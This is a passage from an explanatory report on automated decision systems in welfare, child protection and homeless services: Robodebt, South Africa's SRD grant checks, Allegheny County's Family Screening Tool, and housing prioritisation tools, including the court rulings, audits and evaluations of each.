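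Beach puts the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost $2,000 each. It took money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* also mentions demands from debt collectors.

These totals do not give a false positive rate, because a debt was unlawful if the government had not properly established it. Some people did owe something. When the department recalculated certain debts from better evidence, the new figure was at least as large as the sum it had already collected.

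### What the Royal Commission found

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description that Attorney-General Rowland later quoted in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*.

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. According to the Commission's findings, quoted by Beach, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, of advice that the plan would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.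 The Commission found that Morrison had failed in his duty to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the scheme was lawful. Ministers expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

The Commission concluded that by the start of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair, cruel and probably illegal, and that the government should have dropped or drastically revised it then. It ran for almost three more years. During that time the human services minister, Alan Tudge, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. This was a secondary use of their records, and the Commission called it an abuse of power.

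Information Age reports that the Commission linked at least two suicides to the scheme, and Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The Commission also found that the scheme had traumatised people "on the off chance they might owe money". A demand for several thousand dollars is frightening for someone with no savings, even if it later proves wrong.

### Two settlements

The parties reached the first settlement, worth $112 million, in 2020, and the court approved it in June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, this covered interest and legal costs, and the government also agreed not to pursue certain people for invalid debts. Class members received their shares in 2022.

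The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the class's lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or recklessly ignored the possibility. Two class members applied in 2024 to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million, without admitting liability. Of that, $475 million was for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs.

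The court approved the deal on 23 June 2026 and ordered the government to transfer the $475 million within ten business days to the law firm administering the settlement. People who had lost money to an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, can take $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them another loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. On 21 October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* still gave only expected payment dates for individuals, October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 onwards for assessed claims.

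Most of the people affected will get nothing from the second settlement because, unlike the first, it required them to register, and only about 34% did. The judge accepted that many class members probably struggle with any kind of officialdom, but thought the registration rate neither impressively high nor troublingly low. Even so, the requirement again put people who could not deal with an official letter at risk of losing out.

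Lawyers for the class action put the total won or refunded at more than $2.4 billion, according to Information Age. About $1 billion of that appears to be debts the government cancelled before collecting them. If the government refunded everything it collected, refunds and settlements together come to about $1.4 billion, not counting the cost of running the scheme.

### South Africa: when a deposit counts as income

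South Africa created its grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to some 8 million people aged 18 to 59. To qualify, a person must have no more than R624 a month to live on. The High Court judgment on the grant's rules, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), sets out how the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) tests this.

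People apply online, declare that they lack means and answer questions about how they support themselves. SASSA then looks for them in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checks with their banks how much money has come in, and repeats this every month. If the two checks give different results, SASSA uses the bank's.

One check treats people listed in the unemployment insurance database as currently supported, although their names may remain there after the payments have stopped. The bank check treats deposits as income, whatever they were for. Suppose a man with no earnings receives R700 from his brother to buy school shoes for the brother's children. The deposit is above R624, so he loses that month's grant. A loan or money he was holding for a neighbour would have the same effect. The organisations that brought the case also alleged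 that the bank check counted transfers within a household twice and sometimes registered income when no money had arrived.

Applicants cannot opt out of the bank check because the regulations have required them since 2024 to give SASSA correct bank details for it. Some families share an account, so the check also covers the money of relatives who never applied. However, the case was based on the rights to equality and social assistance, not on privacy.

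In a 2021 report, the research unit SALDRU and a team at the National Treasury estimated that the system wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. They inferred this from the age of the employment data, which were one to two years old, and from how often South Africans move in and out of work. The estimate was based partly on talks with officials, not on an audit, and it was made before the bank check took precedence. According to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), the grant's challengers cited a similar figure on appeal in 2026, a database error rate of 33%.

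When new regulations took effect in April 2022, grant approvals fell within a month from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, mostly because fewer people applied. Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and the share approved stayed at about 69%, so this much-quoted drop is weaker evidence about the checks than it seems. In *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the decline in recipients to the updated digital process. The regulations did make applications online-only, but they also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, before a lawsuit led the government to raise it to R624. The figures don't show how many people were deterred by the online form and how many by the lower limit.

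### The High Court's ruling and the government's defence

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants brought the case in 2023. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour. He held that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support means other regular money to which the person has a legal right. The brother's R700 therefore counts as neither income nor financial support. The judge declared invalid the online-only rule and the regulations behind the database and bank checks, and ordered a plan to raise both the grant and the income limit. He called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's databases up to date. He allowed the application form's questions about money, because SASSA may ask about a gift as long as it does not treat the gift as income.

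Twala accepted that public money needs safeguards, but he found these ones inaccurate and concluded that the government kept using them in order to reduce the number of recipients. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but budgeted for far fewer.

The government denies any such purpose. Its lawyers told the High Court that no other method could prove individual income as reliably as the bank check. They repeated the defence before the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026 (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, said that no system handling millions of applications is perfect and that "some compromises have to be made". Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and its parent department, said there were about 15 million people on the system and that human decisions would bring "administrative paralysis". He argued that verification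 has to be quick because the grant is awarded month by month.

Cost is the other part of the defence. The Treasury said that raising the grant and the income limit could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, though the challengers replied that these were maximum figures and that they wanted gradual increases. The Treasury had also warned the High Court about the cost of not counting loans and gifts as income. The judgment gives this figure inconsistently, in some places as an increase of up to R60 billion a year and in another as an increase to R60 billion. The second is more plausible, because R60 billion pays for about 13.5 million people at R370 a month, and adding that many to the present 8 million or so recipients would exceed the 18.3 million people the government thought were poor enough to qualify.

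Scale is a good reason to automate the first check, but a weaker reason to let that check refuse people. SASSA could pay everyone who passes and ask the others what the deposit was for. That would still be a lot of work, since more than 6 million people on the system do not receive the grant, but many of their cases would presumably involve a regular wage and take little time.

The appeal court reserved its judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the SRD grant to March 2028 and is delaying a permanent income-support policy until the court rules.

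### False debts, wrongful refusals and appeals

Robodebt assigned real earnings to the wrong fortnights, while the South African bank check counts money that is not earnings. The consequences differ more than the mistakes. A false debt leaves a record of how much each person was charged and paid, so a court could later count the debts and the government could refund them. A wrongful refusal leaves only a rejected application that looks like a correct one. A year of refusals costs a person R4,440, which is less than many Robodebts, but that person's income may not cover food. Twala ordered SASSA to plan how it would pay people it had approved but not paid, who made up 10% to 15% of successful applicants each month. He did not order back pay for people wrongly refused, which the challengers had not requested.

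Australians could appeal a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review the merits of the case and repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt. These decisions helped only the people who had appealed. The government kept using averaging against everyone else, and most people did not know that others had won.

In South Africa, a refused applicant had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal, but the regulations barred evidence that was not in the original application. The man with the R700, for example, could not have added a note from his brother. A tribunal that sees the same records will usually reach the same decision, so the 99% rejection rate that the challengers cited on appeal is weak evidence that the refusals were right. The government conceded in the High Court that the process was too narrow, and Twala struck out the ban. Van Eeden still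 told the appeal judges that people wrongly excluded by outdated records could appeal and have the information corrected.

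## Allegheny County: predicting which children will be removed from home

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool was the first of its kind in child protection, and the county has since advised other places considering one. Mistakes are hard to undo. If the county closes a report it should have pursued, a child may be badly hurt. An investigation can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong, and some investigations end with a court placing the child in foster care.

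### From a hotline call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, so the tool affects only the remaining reports, which make up about 85% of the total. Most of these allege neglect, which can mean anything from poor hygiene to bad housing. Hotline screeners choose which of the remaining reports to pursue. Before 2016, screeners could look families up in the county's linked records but had little guidance on how to use what they found, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Screeners also rarely learned what happened to a family afterwards.

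The tool uses records about everyone named in the report, including siblings, parents, other members of the household and the alleged perpetrator. It draws on earlier child-welfare reports, birth records, and court and jail records. It has also used records of mental-health care, drug treatment and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It does not use race as an input.

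For each child, the tool estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates, and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the past records on which the developers tested the model, so a 20 means that the child's estimated risk would have been in the top 5% of those records. Even so, fewer than half of the children who score 20 are later removed, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

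The screener sees one result for the whole household, taken from the highest-scoring child. If that score is 18 or more, and the children are not all in their late teens, a "high risk" label replaces the number and the default is to investigate. Closing the report then requires a supervisor's approval. For low scores in households without young children, the tool recommends closing the report, but the screener can investigate anyway without anyone's approval. The investigators who visit the family do not see the score.

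### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The model is trained to predict removal, which officials and a court decide, although the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Records of removals leave out harm that nobody reports, and they can include children whose parents would have coped with some help. If investigators are quicker to seek removal when parents are poor or disabled, a model trained on their decisions will rate such parents as riskier.

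The tool can also influence its own future training data, because a child usually has to come to the county's attention before a court can order removal. Keeping the score from investigators limits this feedback, but the score still affects which families they visit. *AI Mismatches* (2025) also points out that hotline workers are trying to judge whether a child is safe now, while the tool predicts something that may happen two years later.

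In *Better Together?*, a study of a similar tool in Colorado, Grimon and Mills (2025) argue that removal is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. The Colorado tool was also trained to predict removal, and children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. Removal is therefore a label that carries some information about harm, at least in a model that relies mainly on a family's child-welfare history.

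Allegheny's tool uses much more than that history, including records of public service use, which critics regard mainly as a sign of poverty. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports the developers' defence that using these data may be justified if they make the predictions more accurate. But accuracy here means predicting removals correctly. If poor families lose their children more often partly because officials see more of them, data about poverty will improve the predictions without showing that their children are in any more danger.

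The same difficulty weakens the ethical review that the county commissioned from Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, which found the tool appropriate chiefly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. Its greater accuracy is a good reason to prefer the tool to unaided guesswork for predicting removals, but a weaker one for identifying which children are in danger.

### What changed after 2016

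About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but half of its neglect reports involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and her co-authors examined nearly 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019 to see whether the gap between Black and white families changed when the county introduced the tool. Their method assumes that the gap would have followed the same trend without the tool. They also calculated the scores that earlier families, going back to 2013, would have received, to compare families with similar scores.

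Before the county introduced the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among families scoring 18 to 20, it shrank by 6.0 points, or about 65%. The overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, but the improvement among high-scoring families lasted. This suggests that the default to investigate mattered more than the scores shown to screeners.

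For removals, the researchers compared neglect reports with abuse reports, all of which the county investigates with or without the tool. Any other reform that changed how the county treated Black families would probably have affected abuse cases too. Relative to abuse reports, the racial gap in removals within three months of a neglect report fell by 1.7 points, about half its earlier size. This result is less certain, because chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time if the tool had no effect.

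The evaluation also counted errors, treating an investigation as needed only if the child was removed from home within six months. The table converts its figures to rates per 1,000 neglect reports.

| Per 1,000 neglect reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child was later removed (false negatives) | 15 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Investigated, but no child was removed (false positives) | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |

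In each group, the county missed about three fewer removals and carried out about 15 fewer investigations that did not lead to one. Both measures are rough. The first leaves out children who were still being harmed but whom nobody reported again. The second counts an investigation as a mistake even if it brought the family help that kept the child at home. When Rittenhouse and colleagues instead counted investigations that did not substantiate any allegation, the drop was larger, from 217 to 178 per 1,000 for white families and from 248 to 202 for Black families.

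Investigations that did not lead to a removal became more common among the highest scorers, as expected under a rule that sends investigators by default. The researchers think the trade-off was worthwhile because leaving a child in severe danger is the worse mistake, but they acknowledge that they do not know how much good or harm an investigation does.

Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. They still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data-analytics company, all of which they disclose. Their involvement makes outside evidence more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong. An earlier evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University also found a smaller racial gap. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) attributes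 the change to more white children having cases opened. The earlier evaluation found no sign that screeners had become more consistent. The 2026 evaluation, which covered more screeners and a longer period, found that racial gaps varied less from one screener to another.

The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019), a campaign group, objected to calling this progress. It argued that the county should treat Black families more like white ones, "not the other way around". The 2026 results suggest that the tool brought more high-risk white families into the investigated group. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether investigations help such families, which a narrower gap does not show.

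Allegheny County's summaries tend to be more favorable than the research behind them. The county's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that the investigation gap among the highest scorers fell by 83%, while the published paper reports 65%. The larger figure probably comes from an earlier draft. The county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), a summary, reports that racial differences in outcomes decreased. The county's full report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2024), adds that some widened.

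### The audit and the disability complaints

The ACLU and HRDAG examined whether the designers' choices were fair to the families being scored. The county gave them records from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, and the weights of the model version in use in 2021. The county has since replaced that version, but the auditors believed that several of the choices they criticised remained.

One of these choices was to judge a household by its highest-scoring child. By design, 15% of the test records score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, an only child's household would have a 15% chance of reaching 18, and a household with three children would have a chance of

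1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%.

Siblings share many of the same records, so the real difference is smaller, but the rule still makes large families more likely to be labeled "high risk". In the auditors' example, a report concerns a five-year-old who scores 5, but a teenage sibling scores 18, so the whole household gets the label. The rule labeled 33% of Black households "high risk", compared with 20% of others. Reports involving Black children also tend to involve more children, which may explain part of the difference.

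The audit's other main criticism was that families cannot escape their records. A parent who finishes drug treatment or stays out of jail for ten years still has the history. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) says such inputs cast "permanent suspicion" on families and give them no means of recourse. The group also found that using county mental-health services for a condition such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder could raise a score. A summary from the ACLU of Florida says that other designs could have discriminated less without meaningful loss of accuracy. The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and received no reply before they published.

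The audit and the 2026 evaluation can both be right, because the tool may rate more Black households as high risk while screeners who use it treat families less unequally than they did without it. A Carnegie Mellon University study, reported in the NCJA news digest, is consistent with this. The tool recommended investigating nearly a third of cases involving Black children and less than 21% of those involving white children, and screeners reduced the difference. The gap in the tool's recommendations was about as large as the gap before the tool was introduced, so letting the tool decide alone might have brought no improvement.

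The tool's treatment of disability became a separate dispute. In October 2022 Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer, complained to the US Justice Department on behalf of a father in the Hackney family, who has an intellectual disability and was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. Ho and Burke (2023) reported in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* that the tool had at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders. It had also used data on Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for people with disabilities.

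The county replied that these data help to predict removal, and that parents with disabilities may well need extra support. It said it had updated the tool several times and sometimes taken disability data out. The point about support is reasonable, but a high score leads to an investigation, and any support comes afterwards. Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, objected that the data describe things parents cannot change, not how they behave. The county does not tell families or their lawyers the scores, so the Hackneys could not show whether the tool had played any part in their case.

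Anonymous sources told Ho and Burke that civil-rights lawyers at the Justice Department had urged people to file complaints about the tool. The department declined to comment and does not appear to have announced any outcome since. The county said it had not heard from the department.

### When screeners see a wrong score

The county's main reply to its critics is that people make the decisions. A software fault in the tool's first version allowed an unusual test of that claim. Some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores shown were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners did between August 2016 and December 2017.

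Screeners agreed 66% of the time when the tool labelled a case for investigation by default, and 57% of the time when that label was a mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners had evidently noticed real differences between the cases.

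These results are more encouraging for children whom the tool underrates than for families it overrates. Most wrongly labelled families were still investigated, although some would have been anyway because many of the errors were small. It also helped that the screeners could open the records that the score summarised and had learned to decide without it. Staff who have always worked with the tool might catch fewer errors. Someone looking at a file can also spot a missing history fairly easily, but a file shaped by years of closer scrutiny of poor families looks much like any other.

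*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which screeners said they had received little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. They had turned learning about it into a shared game.

Workers elsewhere have paid less attention to their scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman et al., 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The workers ignored middling scores and noticed very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they seldom changed their decision, saying the algorithm put too much weight on the past and did not account for context. Those objections are often correct, but workers can also use them to dismiss an accurate score.

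### A trial that measured harm outside the agency

Larimer County, also in Colorado, tested a similar tool in a randomised trial covering 4,681 children. Between November 2020 and March 2022, screening teams saw the scores for some households, chosen at random, but not for others. The tool relied mostly on past child-welfare records, and no score led to an investigation by default. It ranked children slightly better than Allegheny's did. Given one child who was later removed and one who was not, it would score the removed child higher about 76% of the time, compared with 72% for Allegheny's tool.

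Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records so that they weren't judging the agency by its own decisions. They combined six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that better care might have prevented, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the scores. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not how to combine them, so the index result is a little less certain than its significance test suggests.

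The teams seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Children whose reports they closed went on to have fewer worrying hospital visits, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they did visit. Siblings, custody and recent changes came up more often in meeting notes when the score was available. One plausible explanation is that the score gave the team a quick summary of a family's history, leaving more time to discuss what was happening now.

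Simulations suggested that automatically investigating the top scorers would have produced no better results and would have increased investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. The trial provides weaker evidence about race, because only 170 of the children were Black and some of the comparisons rest on groups of about two dozen. The trial was also part of a research programme led by the two developers of Allegheny's tool, although the hospital data came from elsewhere.

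Larimer's results are the best evidence that such a score can protect children, but they do not justify everything Allegheny does, because Larimer's tool used far fewer kinds of records and did not prescribe decisions. In Allegheny, most of the gain in racial equality seems to have come from the default of investigating high scorers. A county that copied Larimer might therefore protect children without narrowing its racial gap much, while one that copied Allegheny would accept more investigations of high scorers for the sake of racial equality and fewer missed cases.

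### What families agreed to

The Allegheny tool does not depend on a family's consent. Someone else reports the family, and the screener runs the tool before an investigator has spoken to the parents. A mother who gave her details to a county clinic to get treatment for depression may never have imagined their secondary use in a neglect score years later. If she had known, she might have avoided the clinic, which would have been bad for her and possibly for her child.

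Asking for consent after a report would not work well either, since a parent who was hurting a child could refuse. This risk justifies checking some records without permission when the allegation is serious, but it is a weaker argument for searching hundreds of details about everyone in the household because a caller complained about a dirty kitchen.

Hello Baby, a voluntary county programme for families with newborns, uses a predictive model to find the families who might benefit most from support. *AI Mismatches* compares this model with the county's screening tool and concludes that Hello Baby's model needs only moderate accuracy to be useful. If it picks a family that is doing fine, the parents can turn down the offer of support, whereas the same mistake by the screening tool may lead to an investigation. The county's argument that parents with disabilities may need extra support also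 makes more sense for Hello Baby, because a high score there is meant to lead to support.

Parents who accept help have not necessarily agreed to be profiled. The model has to score families before staff know whom to approach, so parents have a real choice only if they hear about the scoring beforehand and can refuse it without losing the help. They also need to trust that hotline staff will never see the score. A mother who suspects they will has good reason to turn the visitor away, and she may be one of the people the programme most wants to reach.

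## Homeless services: sensitive questions as the route to housing

In Allegheny County, a parent's jail record or history of mental-health care can raise a family's risk score in the hotline tool, while similar records can improve a homeless person's chance of getting housing. Homeless services in the United States and Canada commonly give priority for housing to the people they judge most vulnerable. Applicants therefore improve their chances by disclosing the worst things that have happened to them, often to a stranger.

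### From the first questions to a place in the queue

Homeless services used to work mostly on a first-come, first-served basis, according to *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024). Since 2012, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required the communities it funds to assess everyone in a standard way and prioritize the most vulnerable, according to the USC Center for AI in Society's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023). Canada has similar rules. A person comes in through a phone line, a shelter or an outreach worker, and staff open a record in a shared database, which in the US is called a homeless management information system. After an assessment, staff offer housing to people with high priority as places become available.

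For years the usual assessment was the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). The consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions created it in 2013, and more than a quarter of America's roughly 400 local homeless systems soon reported using it. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in Los Angeles. The tool's 35 questions cover housing history, risks, daily life and health, and the answers give a score from 0 to 17. A score of 8 or more used to put someone in line for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with help from a caseworker.

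One question asks whether people have threatened or tried to harm themselves or anyone else (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020). Others ask about alcohol and drugs. In the second version, a single yes/no question covers selling sex, running drugs and sharing needles. About 65% of the score comes from questions about health.

### What people sign, and what refusing costs

According to Housing Forward's *HMIS Client Consent and Release of Information* (2026), a form from North Texas, HUD requires the agencies it funds to use the database, although the database has no electronic link to HUD. What clients can refuse varies by location.

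All Chicago's *Chicago Homeless Management Information System Client Consent Form for Data Sharing* offers three choices. Full sharing opens the record to every organisation that uses the database. Limited sharing restricts it to the agency taking the details, the database administrators and the team that coordinates housing referrals, so the client must repeat everything at the next agency. Staff should automatically select limited sharing for survivors of domestic violence or trafficking. Clients who choose no sharing stay out of the database and still get whatever emergency help the agency can give, but they accept that they "may not be eligible for as many housing or other service opportunities". Consent lasts until the client withdraws it, and withdrawal doesn't take back information that other agencies already have.

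In California, under the form from Orange County HMIS (2024), providers may not refuse services to someone who does not sign. People who sign share their case notes, income and any history of domestic violence they have reported. 2-1-1 Orange County (2025) tells clients that a non-profit runs the database. San Luis Obispo County's *HMIS Consent for Release of Information* (2026) promises that refusal will not lead to a denial of services "at this agency", but this does not cover housing offered by another agency. In Cincinnati, staff must enter clients' details even if the clients refuse to share them, and mark those records private, according to Strategies to End Homelessness' *Entering HMIS Client Consent / Release of Information in Clarity*.

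A man who refuses in Chicago may therefore keep a bed for the night but reduce his chance of a permanent home, so his choice is only partly free.

### How well the questionnaire measured need

In *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* (2018), Molly Brown and colleagues studied 1,495 people who took the assessment between 2014 and 2016. Total scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services, and the type of housing people had obtained was a better predictor. This is weaker evidence against the tool than it may seem, because high scorers were meant to get better housing, and those who stayed in it would not return.

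A more basic test is whether the same person would get a similar score again. *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025), from NLIHC, a US housing coalition, summarises a study of Utah records from 2014 to 2022 that included 7,169 people who took the VI-SPDAT. The questions did not consistently measure the same thing. Scores agreed less when a different provider repeated the assessment than when the same one did, and agreement fell most when six months to a year had passed. Some of that fall must reflect real changes in people's lives, but whatever the cause, last year's score is a bad guide to this year's need. The full-length SPDAT, whose assessors receive more training, was more reliable.

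In Los Angeles, White clients tended to score higher than others. That alone does not prove bias, but Johnston and colleagues also report that Black clients returned to homelessness at much higher rates, although they received permanent supportive housing at least as often as other groups. These returns suggest that Black clients' needs were not lower, though poor housing or discrimination by landlords could also explain them. The health questions may contribute to the gap in scores, because someone who has seldom seen a doctor has fewer diagnoses to report.

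OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT. According to the National Alliance to End Homelessness' *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (2022), OrgCode was concerned that communities were allocating housing on the score alone and that some had not trained their staff properly. Los Angeles has revised the questions and now uses the score to determine eligibility rather than the order of the queue.

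### Hidden need and old answers

Brown's team suggested in Homeless Hub (2018) that the tool's weaknesses might come partly from people giving inaccurate answers to sensitive questions. Suppose a woman would score 9 if she told the worker everything. She denies a suicide attempt because she is ashamed of it, and denies selling sex because she fears the police or losing her children. If each denial lowers her score by a point, she scores 7 and misses the cut-off for permanent supportive housing. She is a false negative, and staff would see no reason in her file to reassess her.

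She may not know what she lost by not answering, because Los Angeles agencies withhold some details of how they match people to housing, partly to stop applicants from gaming the system. Staff sometimes correct for low scores themselves. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which workers reassessed clients whose scores did not match the workers' impressions of them. This helps only clients whose worker notices a problem.

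Moon and her co-authors studied intake in Toronto, interviewing 31 staff and observing 21 for a total of about 60 hours. One client who came to a shelter straight from hospital, weak and struggling on the stairs, reported no medical issues, and the worker recorded none. Toronto trains its staff to write down what clients tell them, out of respect, and the worker expected a colleague to raise the subject again once the client trusted someone. Only two of the six shelters visited held intakes where other people could not overhear. Others used a dining hall or an open area by the entrance.

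Shelters in Toronto cannot see each other's records. This protects clients' privacy and gives them a fresh start, but it also means clients must answer the same questions repeatedly. The city's call centre asks its main questions again after 24 hours, because a couple may have separated or someone may have developed trouble walking. Tired and frustrated clients then give inconsistent answers. One worker recalled an angry man who gave his race as black, although he looked white to the worker.

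Toronto handles clients' reluctance to answer by updating their records over time. A client who won't name a next of kin on arrival may offer a friend's number months later. The city deliberately avoided separate risk scores like the VI-SPDAT because people it consulted found that such tools can be biased. Its approach suits caseworkers if they have time to build trust, but it makes the database hard to use for training a model. An entry of "no medical issues" may mean that a client was healthy or that he wanted to get through the questions and lie down. The researchers did not interview homeless people, so the explanations for clients' reluctance come mainly from staff.

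### Using records instead of answers

In August 2020, Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT as its main tool with a score from 1 to 10 built from the county's own records. The county's web page *Allegheny Housing Assessment* lists as one advantage that staff no longer have to ask sensitive questions during a housing crisis. The score originally combined the chances that a person would enter a psychiatric ward, go to jail or visit an emergency room at least four times if they went without housing for the next year.

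The county has since added the chance of further homelessness, which now makes up half the score. According to the methodology report, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the old version barely predicted this. When comparing someone who later became homeless with someone who did not, it ranked the first person higher only 54% of the time, while random ranking would do so 50% of the time. The new version does so 68% of the time. Among people who score 10, 58% use a shelter or meet street outreach workers within a year, compared with 32% of everyone assessed. To estimate risk without help, the county trained the model only on people who had not received housing and gave more weight to those who resembled people who had received it.

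Scoring people from records rather than their own answers reduces the errors that come from shame. A man who doesn't mention an overdose cannot easily remove the hospital's claim from his Medicaid record, so he also loses some control over what the housing office knows. People who have just moved to the county or who avoid doctors have few records, so they may score low even if they are very ill.

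The update would also shift housing from women to men. Women would make up 23% of the single people scoring 10, down from 30%. The county attributes this to men's higher risk of homelessness, 38% compared with 26% for women. But the label does not cover a woman who stays with a violent partner because she has nowhere else to go.

### The case for ranking, and its limits

Los Angeles had more than 75,000 homeless people in early 2024 and about 22,000 permanent housing units, most of them occupied. With so few homes, any rule for assigning them will leave most people without one, even if the rule doesn't use a score.

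*Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* (Díaz, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) argues for predicting who will become homeless long-term. Half of shelter stays in the county last no more than about two weeks, while a fifth of shelter users account for 64% of the nights. Arranging a home can take months, so a home offered without screening may go to someone who would soon have left anyway. Under the federal "chronic homelessness" rule, people qualify only after being homeless for a year or repeatedly over several years, and someone who finds a friend's sofa may lose their place. The county's model predicts long-term homelessness when a person enters a shelter. Of the 1% it ranks highest, 41% become homeless long-term, compared with 12.5% of all entrants. The paper estimates that housing the highest-risk people would prevent about 2.4 times as much shelter use per home as housing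 the average resident. These are projections by staff at the county's Department of Human Services, and even the top 10% of scores would include only a quarter of the people who go on to long-term homelessness.

Caseworkers' judgement is a stronger alternative to scoring than defenders of scoring tend to admit. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) examined decisions in St. Louis between 2007 and 2014, when caseworkers had no scoring formula. Their choices were largely consistent. Households they placed in transitional housing when simple rules pointed to emergency shelter benefited more than randomly chosen households would have. Households they placed in emergency shelter when the rules pointed to transitional housing did not lose significantly more than average. However, a model estimated these benefits, and consistent decisions can still be prejudiced. The study also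 covers only households that reached the service.

Ranking has a further cost when homes are very scarce, as Moon and Guha (2026) show in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Take a rule that houses every family before any single adult. As long as there are too few homes for all the families, the chance that a member of some group gets one is

(share of the group living in families) × (places available / number of people in families).

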